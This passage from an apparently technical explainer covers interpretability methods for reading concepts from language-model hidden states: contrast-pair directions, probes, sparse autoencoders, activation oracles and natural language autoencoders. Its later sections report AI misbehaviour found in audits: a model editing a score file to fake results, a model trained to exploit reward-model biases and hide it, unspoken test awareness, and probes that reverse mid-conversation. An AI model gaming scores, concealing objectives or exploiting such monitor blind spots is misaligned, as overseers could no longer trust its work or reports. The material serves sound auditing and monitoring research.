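which is the dot product h · v in another notation. In their detailed recipe, they first normalise the new hidden state with the settings from the training data.

Subtracting the average can remove the direction that PCA is meant to find. Suppose each difference is an honest state minus its dishonest partner, and honesty contributes the same vector to every difference. The average then contains all of that contribution, so subtracting it removes the contribution from the data. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing every second difference, so that the inputs to PCA are (−1)ⁱ(A_f^+(i) − A_f^−(i)). Honesty's contribution then has opposite signs in the two halves of the data, so the average is close to zero and the contrast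 remains as variation. For concepts, random pairing has a similar effect. The software framework *EasySteer* (2025) offers two versions of PCA. One subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its members, which is the same as including every difference once in each direction at half its length. The other applies PCA to the unmodified differences.

LAT needs the few labels mentioned earlier to set the sign and pick the layer, although it is often described as unsupervised. The sign of the first principal component is arbitrary because v and −v account for the same variance, so PCA doesn't determine which way points towards flattery and which towards candour. Zou and colleagues compare the scores with binary labels and flip v if necessary. *EasySteer* flips it if the positive examples have a lower average projection than the negative ones. For concepts such as probability and risk, Zou and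 colleagues computed the direction from 50 pairs and chose the layer with another 25.

The sign of a direction is only one bit of information, but it is easy to get wrong when the direction is weak. If a direction ranks 60% of pairs correctly and a researcher sets its sign by majority vote over five labelled pairs, the sign will be wrong 32% of the time. If the direction ranks 90% of pairs correctly, the risk falls below 1%.

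### Four calculations compared

For the last step of LAT, Zou and colleagues tried PCA and the other three methods in this table. They also tried an even simpler shortcut, subtracting the hidden state of "Hate" from that of "Love".

| Calculation | Direction | What the labels do |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Average positive state minus average negative state | Divide the examples into two classes |
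| Logistic-regression probe | The weights that best predict the class | Divide the examples into two classes |
| PCA of pair differences | The line along which the differences vary most | Set the sign |
| k-means | The gap between the centres of two automatically formed clusters | Set the sign |

The difference in means has a simple justification. Suppose we want one vector v that, added to each negative state, brings it as close as possible to its positive partner. We minimise the average squared error over N pairs:

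L(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ |h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ − v|²

The gradient is 2v minus twice the average difference, so it is zero when v equals the average difference. Im and Li state this as a theorem and call the difference in means the optimal steering vector. It is optimal for this objective, which concerns distances between hidden states. This does not establish that the vector best separates the two classes or that it changes what the model does.

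PCA optimises something else, and four pairs are enough to show the consequence. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. The first tracks sycophancy, and the second tracks whether the answer letter is A or B. The sycophantic option is A in two of the pairs and B in the other two, and the differences are

(1, 3), (1, 2), (1, −3), (1, −2)

Their mean is (1, 0), the sycophancy direction, because the letter components cancel. PCA subtracts that mean, leaving (0, 3), (0, 2), (0, −3) and (0, −2). These vary only in the second coordinate, so the first principal component is (0, 1), which corresponds to the letter and accounts for 100% of the variance.

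Reversing every second difference doesn't help here. The vectors become (1, 3), (−1, −2), (1, −3) and (−1, 2). Their average is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, but the squares add up to 4 in the first coordinate and 26 in the second, and the first principal component is still (0, 1). Scaling the differences to length 1 doesn't change this result. With reversed signs, the first component depends on which is larger, the squared average shift (here 1) or the variance of the original differences around their average (here 6.5). If the letter had contributed only ±0.5, the first component would have been the sycophancy direction.

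Im and Li observed this kind of failure in Llama-7B-Chat. They plotted hidden states for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) along the direction from each method. The directions from the difference in means and the classifier separated positive from negative examples. The PCA direction did not, and it was nearly perpendicular to the line along which the two classes differed. In steering tests on multiple-choice questions about refusal, the average probability of the target answer was 87.5% with the difference in means, 79.2% with the classifier and 64.5% with PCA of differences.

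Im and Li's pairs ended in answer letters, which may well have contributed to PCA's poor results, as in the example. The letters can't be the whole explanation, because PCA also did poorly with written-out answers. With those answers, the difference in means did best on four behaviours and the classifier on three. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LAT, since Im and Li's formula for it leaves out the alternating signs. They conclude that the first principal component is undefined in their idealised case, where every pair differs by exactly the same vector. With alternating signs, the component would be that vector.

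PCA works best when the template makes the concept the most prominent thing that varies. On the utility data, Zou and colleagues found that the first component explained far more of the variance than any of the next nine. k-means depends on the same condition. It starts with two centres, assigns each hidden state to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these last two steps until nothing changes. On states like those in the example, it would sort the answers into As and Bs. Wehner and colleagues describe another use, in which researchers cluster the pair differences and train one probe per cluster to detect different aspects of a concept. This might suit sycophancy, which takes several forms.

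A logistic-regression probe looks for the best way to tell the two classes apart. It models the probability that a hidden state is positive as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

and adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels. To see how w relates to the difference in means, suppose both classes follow normal distributions with means μ⁺ and μ⁻ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how far the states spread in each direction. In the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, the quadratic terms cancel and leave

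(μ⁺ − μ⁻)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

so the best weights are w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻). The probe takes the difference in means and gives less weight to noisy directions.

For example, suppose the difference in means is (1, 1) and Σ is diag(1, 4), so the second coordinate has four times the variance of the first. Then w = (1/1, 1/4) = (1, 0.25). Both coordinates shift equally between the classes, but the second is a less reliable sign of a state's class. Scoring along (1, 1) gives an AUROC of about 0.74, compared with about 0.79 along (1, 0.25). However, (1, 1) is better for steering, because adding it to the negative states moves their average exactly onto the positive average, which no multiple of (1, 0.25) can do.

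A probe rarely has enough data to learn Σ. With 5,000 dimensions, the matrix has about 12.5 million distinct entries, and 200 hidden states are too few to estimate them. A probe with so many weights can also fit 200 labels perfectly by fitting chance patterns in the sample. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which moves the probe towards the difference in means. When all the weights are zero, the probe gives every example a probability of one half, so its first training step is proportional to the sum of the positive states minus the sum of the negative ones. Im and Li show that this step points close to the ideal direction in their constant-shift case, and that later steps can move away from it, especially when there are few examples.

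The best calculation therefore depends on the data and the purpose. *SwordBench* (2026), a comparison on image models, found that logistic regression and a related classifier, the support vector machine, separated concepts best in messy real-world data. On simpler tasks, methods based on averages and variances often steered better, although they detected concepts less well. Among these tasks, LAT did best on images with artificial watermarks, and PCA did best on images with added noise or blur. Zou and colleagues found a similar split for utility, which logistic regression detected most accurately but with little influence on the model's behaviour. A regularised probe suits a detector with plenty of labelled data. The difference in means is safer with few examples, or when the same direction will be used for a causal test.

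### Learning directions with a non-linear predictor

All four calculations look for a linear pattern from the start. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, instead fit a non-linear predictor and then ask which directions it is sensitive to. Their tool, the Recursive Feature Machine, begins with a predictor f that estimates the label of a hidden state from its similarity to the training examples. At each training state hᵢ it computes the gradient ∇f(hᵢ), the direction in which a small step would change the prediction fastest. It then averages these gradients into a matrix:

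M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

The next round fits f again, using M to measure similarity so that differences along influential directions count for more. After a few rounds, the top eigenvector of M becomes the concept vector for that layer. This is the direction to which f is most sensitive overall. The search for it is non-linear, but the result is still a direction. If f were linear with weights w, every gradient would equal w, and the method would return the direction of an ordinary probe.

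They also combine layers by computing features at each one and training a second predictor on the features from all layers. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.3-70B on harmful requests to AI agents (AgentHarm), toxic messages (ToxicChat) and untruthful answers (TruthGen). The numbers are F1 scores, which balance the share of flagged items that are positive against the share of positives that are flagged. A perfect score is 1.

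| Method | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Feature Machine, best layer | 0.850 | 0.686 | 0.909 |
| Linear regression, best layer | 0.669 | 0.734 | 0.907 |
| Linear regression, layers combined | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.906 |
| LAT, best layer | 0.595 | 0.324 | 0.884 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

Reading hidden states clearly beat asking GPT-4o on two of the three tasks, although the probes, unlike GPT-4o, had been trained on labelled examples for the task. The evidence that non-linear probes do better than linear ones is weaker. The Recursive Feature Machine had a large lead over single-layer linear regression on AgentHarm, but combining layers closed most of that gap, and the linear methods were ahead on ToxicChat. A small model trained for ToxicChat scored 0.772 there, higher than all of these methods. LAT scored lowest among the hidden-state methods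 on every task, which is some indication that finding a direction without labels reduces performance.

Another advantage of the non-linear learner is that it accepts graded labels. Beaglehole and colleagues trained it on product reviews rated from 1 to 5, whereas a difference in means would need a cut-off between good and bad. Linear regression could also use the ratings.

A later version of the method, published in *Science* in February 2026, covered 512 concepts, from fear of marriage to the persona of Ada Lovelace. For the concept of a conspiracy theorist, the team used 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that were not, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding a concept and steering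 towards it took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples.

### Features that need several dimensions

Some concepts don't fit on a single line, whatever method is used to find it. The standard example is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent them in a circle, in calendar order. It also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out, for example, which day comes a given number of days after another.

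Suppose the seven days of the week sit at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, and we score them along the direction that points at Monday. Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday both score −0.22, and Thursday and Friday both score −0.90. Because the days before and after Monday get the same score, we need a second, perpendicular direction to distinguish them. The two directions span a plane, which a researcher can find by averaging the hidden states for each day, as for a difference in means, and running PCA on the seven averages.

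If the days of the week lie on a circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday may also have a meaning, such as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues reported that mentioning a time of day shifted a day's hidden state towards its neighbour. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little support for this idea in Llama-3.1-8B. Mentioning a clock time moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the state along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train. Clock time had a separate direction, nearly perpendicular to the plane of the days.

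They also measured how strongly small changes to a layer-2 state affected layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest around the seven days and higher between them, so moving evenly around the circle produced jumps in behaviour. In almost 33,000 passages of ordinary web text, the hidden states formed seven clusters with none in the gaps. Llama appears to have seven separate states arranged in a circle. Similarly, a researcher can compute a score halfway between "candid" and "sycophantic" along an ordinary direction, but has to show separately that the model treats it as half sycophantic.

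### Features that change over a conversation

A direction computed from short prompts may also stop meaning the same thing later in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues trained a regularised logistic-regression probe for factuality on yes/no questions with no preceding conversation. They summarised how well it separated right from wrong answers by a margin,

margin = Σ (φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻))

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ the factual answer to question q and a⁻ the false one. They then told Gemma that it was opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers. On new science questions the margin turned negative, meaning that the false answers now scored as more factual. A probe for ethics reversed in the same way.

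The simplest explanation is that the probe had learned to detect which answer the model was supposed to give, rather than which answer was true. In the training data, these were always the same. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set, so that the probe had to rely on a feature that did not change when the expected answer flipped.

Even this more robust probe reversed in some conversations. Two of these were replayed dialogues, a published one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and another in which it talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, the probe scored factual answers to questions about those topics as less factual than false ones. A conversation that Gemma itself took part in had much the same effect as a replayed one, while a science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a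 much weaker effect.

Answers to basic science questions kept roughly their original scores throughout, so the direction as a whole had not reversed. Only scores for answers about the conversation's topic changed, as they would if the model represented what was true for the character it was playing. This complicates monitoring, because a developer who checks the probe with general-knowledge questions during such a conversation would find it working normally, even though its readings on the topic under discussion had reversed.

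## Finding features that were not specified in advance

Researchers have to know which behaviour they are looking for before they can write contrast pairs, and auditors of a new model often don't. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. A direction for Russian text would only have confirmed what the auditors could already see. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write that audits begin with vague hypotheses about why a model acted as it did, and that it is hard to imagine which question would have led to the cause of the language switching. A hidden objective can be even harder to find, because the model may not do anything odd enough to attract attention.

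Researchers have tried three ways of finding features that were not specified in advance. One is to learn a large dictionary of directions from ordinary text and look at which entries are active. Another is to train a language model to answer questions about hidden states. The third is to train a language model to describe a hidden state in prose without being asked a question, which produces the output that is easiest to read but hardest to check.

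### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a hidden state h from the entries of a learned dictionary. It computes a strength for every entry, then adds up the entries in proportion to their strengths:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)  and  ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets negative and small values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one entry, a direction of length 1, and there are many more entries than the hidden state has dimensions. In the simplest version, training minimises

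|h − ĥ|² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

over a large collection of hidden states. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second puts a price λ on every unit of strength, so that only a few entries are active for any one token.

Without the penalty on total strength, the dictionary would be arbitrary, because so many entries can rebuild the same state in many ways. Take the state (1, 1) and three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two together rebuild it with a strength of 1 each, a total of 2, while the third needs a strength of only 1.41, so training favours using the third. If each text involves only a few of the many concepts a model represents, the dictionary with the lowest penalty should have roughly one entry per concept. But when two concepts nearly always occur together, such as flattery and exclamation marks, the dictionary may not separate them, because one entry for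 the combination incurs a smaller penalty than one for each, as in the example.

Training does not label the dictionary's entries, so researchers usually collect the passages that activate an entry most strongly and have a language model describe what they share. An investigator can then search the descriptions for a word like "flattery", or compare two sets of transcripts and look for entries that are more active in one of them. The comparison requires examples of the puzzling behaviour but no theory about it. As with choosing a layer, the investigator needs to confirm the result on fresh examples, because even if all 16,000 entries of a dictionary were unrelated to the behaviour, the best one would still reach an AUROC of about 0.69 on 144 examples by chance.

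*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of existing dictionaries. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts expressing each concept, and each supervised method had 144 training examples per concept. The test set included decoys that used a related word in a different sense. The steering scores, from 0 to 2, combine a judge's ratings of whether the concept appeared, whether the reply followed the instruction and whether it was fluent.

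| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Dictionary entry chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 | not tested |
| Linear Artificial Tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Dictionary entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

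The dictionary entry whose label matched a concept detected it poorly, even though the concepts came from the autoencoders' own labels, which should have given them an advantage. Another entry, chosen with labelled examples, usually did much better, so the dictionaries often contained a good detector with the wrong label. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the labelling, which tends to describe individual tokens and miss abstract concepts. But even the best entry chosen with labelled examples detected concepts less well than a difference in means computed from those examples.

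The benchmark is a weaker guide to behaviours such as sycophancy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so most of the benchmark's concepts must be easy to recognise from vocabulary. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the positive examples while Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a trained method can exploit differences between the two models' writing.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. It tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests and found that classifiers built on dictionary entries did worse than ordinary linear probes, especially on requests unlike the training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In a reply later that year, Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that dictionaries are useful for discovering concepts that nobody has thought to label. They recommended probes when labelled examples can be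 collected, since whoever collects them already knows what to look for.

That reply is fair to the method, but it means the method should be judged by whether it discovers features that were not specified in advance, and the auditing experiment described below gives a discouraging result. Researchers are still working on dictionaries. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from June, includes a variant called turn-averaged sparse autoencoders.

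### A dictionary with words for labels

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, avoids the labelling problem by giving every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction. An investigator reads off a ranked list of words without naming a concept first. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, defines it through the matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],  t′ ≥ t

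The derivative measures how a small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t changes the final layer at that token or a later one. The expectation E averages this effect over token positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying by W_U, the matrix that turns final hidden states into token scores, gives one direction per token. The words at the top of the list are those the state would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across contexts. The averaging separates a general tendency to use a word from effects specific to the current text.

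Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false values. In a simpler case, the model was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the readout although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

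The lens covers only part of what a model represents. It handles only single tokens, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it shows little except the next word. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) reports that the word directions active at any moment account for less than 10% of the variance in a layer and represent about 25 concepts. A word's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't representing the concept. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* adds that the lens shows a model's variables but not how the model computes them.

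Word directions can also help interpret a direction found by other means. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks tokens by their dot product with a direction and approximates the direction as a sum of a few word directions. If a supposed sycophancy direction consisted mainly of "yes" and "agree", that would be a reason to check the contrast pairs used to find it.

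### Models that answer questions about hidden states

A list containing "user", "Russian" and "native" doesn't show how the model connects them. To get full sentences instead, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026, *LATENTQA*) trained a language model, the decoder, to answer questions about another model's hidden states.

The researchers created the training data by using prompts to control what the hidden states should contain. They put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary question about the colour of the sky, and the target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, processed both. OpenAI's o1-preview then wrote questions about the instruction, with answers such as that the assistant would speak like a pirate. The decoder started as a copy of the target model. It received the target's hidden states from layer 15 as if they were input tokens, followed by the question, and learned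 to produce the answer. In part of the data, the researchers withheld the hidden states at the instruction's tokens so that the decoder could not read the word "pirate" directly from them. The dataset had 16,732 items about goals, personas and facts supplied in the prompt.

In one test, the target model played one of 25 scientists. The decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did, although the decoder saw only the target model's hidden states on the user's messages and GPT-4 read the whole conversation. In another test, the decoder named a country's currency from the hidden states of a phrase about the country with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 17.7% for a linear probe. This second result doesn't show that the target model had retrieved the currency, because a decoder that recovers only "Italy" can supply "euro" from its own knowledge.

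Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a broader mixture of about one million examples. It combined the questions about instructions with yes/no questions from existing classification datasets and a task that needs no labels, predicting the words just before or after the recorded tokens. They insert a hidden state v by adding it to the oracle's own state h at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

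h′ = h + |h| v/|v|

They then applied these oracles to models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without using it, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret tested, the oracles matched or beat the best methods that had no access to hidden states.

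Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle merely recovers the input and answers from its own knowledge. They trained target models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the target only a name and asked the oracle about details such as that person's favourite food. The oracle had never seen the biographies, so any success had to come from the hidden states. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, up from 5% without oracle training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

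These oracles also don't indicate when they are guessing, because they weren't trained to express doubt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering models of this kind, simply rewording the questions shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. The question can also suggest its own answer. For example, an oracle asked whether the target model represents the user as a Russian speaker can produce a plausible yes from the question alone.

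### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder takes a hidden state and no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h and writes a description z of up to a few hundred words. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to recover h. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

|h − AR(z)|²

where AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: for the open models, for example, it writes several descriptions of the same state, and training makes the ones that allow better reconstruction more likely. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average hidden state and 1 if it is perfect.

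This objective does not require z to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text up to some token and lists the features that a language model would probably be using there to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the hidden state, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden state from the summary. Reconstruction explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance after this warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after further training. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable. Because of the warm start, the verbalizer first learns to describe hidden states from another model's guesses about them.

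In the language-switching case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" didn't stop the model from replying in Russian. Across five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would use and rarely any other foreign language. The model seemed to focus heavily on the user's supposed native language. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

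In a second case, the testers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An analysis using sparse-autoencoder features supported this account, so dictionaries can still be useful for checking a hypothesis from elsewhere.

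Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's hidden state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, although some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the hidden state with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

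Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it may have just promoted that word. A second edit is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using, because it didn't name the answer it made more common. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt implied a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers more common than a random vector did. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

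### Test awareness and hidden objectives

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better as a result, and it may not mention its suspicion. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken suspicion by taking 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and having a grader read their descriptions. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any description referred to a test. The rate was 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text.

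The measure also changed as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from test awareness. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. But the percentages are useful only for comparisons, because they depend on the number of tokens sampled. If references to tests occurred independently, a rate of 0.6% per description would mark 26% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness that the model openly expresses. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail someone, the measured rate was lower than the rate of written suspicion, and even descriptions of tokens next to the written remarks didn't mention the suspicion.

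The auditing experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model's training data included documents about an invented academic paper listing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent then investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12–15% of audits without access to the training data, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3%.

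Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, with or without the training data. They were trained on general text and had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases. Earlier audits had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, which included the documents about the invented paper. A sparse autoencoder may therefore miss concepts that are rare in its training text, and the concepts most important for an auditor to discover may well be rare. The natural language autoencoder was also trained on general text, but its two halves began as copies of the audited model, so they started with its knowledge of the invented paper.

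The auditors had an advantage they wouldn't normally have, because the researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way up, the depth they used in their other evaluations, mentioned particular biases but not the general idea of reward-model bias. Compute is another obstacle. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so reading every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens.

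### What a readable explanation proves

Many statements in these descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included the title of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were more often right than names or quotations, and that true statements were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for recurring themes and then seek independent evidence for them.

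*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the assertions in their descriptions. Even so, another model that saw only the description answered questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, with 79–86% accuracy, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. The 76–93% figure may overstate the problem, since an assertion can lack support in the text and still be true of the model. For example, a description may mention a rhyme that the model has planned but not yet written.

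More training may not reduce false statements. Their rate stayed roughly flat in the Claude models. When Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models, false or unsupported statements became more common as reconstruction improved. The training objective allows this because a false name can improve reconstruction if it reliably occurs with a certain kind of hidden state.

The objective can also fail to reward true information. Hidden states and reconstructions both have length 1 here, so |h − u|² = 2 − 2h·u for a reconstruction u. If μ(z) is the average of all the hidden states that could have led to description z, the smallest possible average error is

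2 − 2|μ(z)|

Suppose the hidden state is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average is zero, so the error is 2. A description that correctly rules out north and south leaves east and west, whose average is also zero. The error is still 2, so the verbalizer gains nothing by including this information. Lek and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with one that uses the description to help remove noise from a hidden state, and which therefore benefits from partial information. This kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in confabulation.

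Good reconstruction thus shows that a description identifies a hidden state, but not that it explains the state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws this distinction and calls an explanation faithful only if the hidden state plays the role the explanation gives it in producing the output. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead requires each claim to be true of the hidden state and grounded in it. A description could meet that standard and still be wrong about how the model then uses the information. The Russian case is convincing mainly because the researchers found the faulty training data, and once they had found it, it hardly mattered whether each sentence that led them there was true.

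Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested descriptions on questions closer to those an auditor would ask. In one test, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge used the description to decide whether the mark had misled it or it would have made the same mistake anyway. Auditors face a similar problem when a chatbot repeats a user's false belief. Scores rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps and then stopped improving, and none of the researchers' changes to the method clearly helped.

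Other abilities got worse with longer training. Descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding accurate statements throughout training made the text vague, but a short final phase of such rewards reduced false statements without making the descriptions much worse in other ways. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the plateau on misleading hints arose because a hidden state may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite another 2026 study, *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which tested whether several methods of reading hidden states, including natural language autoencoders, help predict how a model's behaviour changes when someone edits the prompt. None improved on predictions made from the transcript alone.

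## Testing whether the readout is accurate

Projecting a token's hidden state onto a direction gives a score. To use these scores to detect sycophantic replies, a researcher has to set a zero point, combine the scores of a reply's tokens into one, and choose a threshold. The researcher can count the detector's errors only after making these choices.

### From a direction to a score

Raw projections are awkward to work with because a few coordinates with large values can dominate them. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests, and first standardised every coordinate by subtracting its average over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. The score is then w · x + b, the weighted sum from the logistic-regression formula, with x for the standardised hidden state. The constant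 b puts the boundary between the classes at zero. A difference in means has no such constant, but one can measure from the midpoint between the two class averages:

s = (h − (μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2) · (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

This score is positive exactly when the hidden state is closer to the sycophantic average than to the candid one.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) considers several ways to combine the scores of a reply's tokens: the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, two weighted averages, and the maximum of rolling means, which is the highest average within a short moving window. In the earlier example, averaging over a 200-token reply diluted the score of 20 flattering tokens from 2 to 0.2. If those tokens are consecutive, the highest average over a 20-token window is their full score of 2. One stray word with a score of 5 raises a window's average to only 0.25. Bajwa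 and Poesio found that the best way to combine tokens varied with the behaviour and the data, so researchers have to choose it using validation examples, as they do the layer.

One can combine layers by averaging their probes' standardised scores or, as Beaglehole and colleagues did, by training a second classifier on those scores. The second classifier should learn from scores on examples that the probes didn't train on. Otherwise it may rely too much on whichever probe has overfitted most.

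The last choice is the threshold, which *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) tunes on validation examples and keeps fixed for the test. Tuning it on the test examples would make the detector look better than it is.

### Recall, false alarms and base rates

Recall is the share of sycophantic replies that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other replies that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so neither figure means much without the other. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It measures how often a sycophantic reply scores higher than another reply, across all pairs of one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic reply. If two sycophantic replies score 3 and 2, and two non-sycophantic replies score 2.5 and 1, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75.

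AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when a threshold stops working. Suppose candid replies score 10 on average and sycophantic ones 12, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold of 11 gives 84% recall and 16% false alarms. If every reply in a new setting scores 1.5 higher, the AUROC is still 0.92, but the false-alarm rate at the old threshold is 69%. Bajwa and Poesio report AUROC rather than accuracy because thresholds aren't comparable between their two ways of computing a direction, or between the training data and new data. This allows a fair comparison of methods, but anyone who deploys one still needs a threshold that works.

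Even a good threshold can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and 1 response in 1,000 shows the behaviour. Among 100,000 responses, 100 show it, and the detector flags 95 of those. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 responses. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate π, the share of alarms that are right is

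precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

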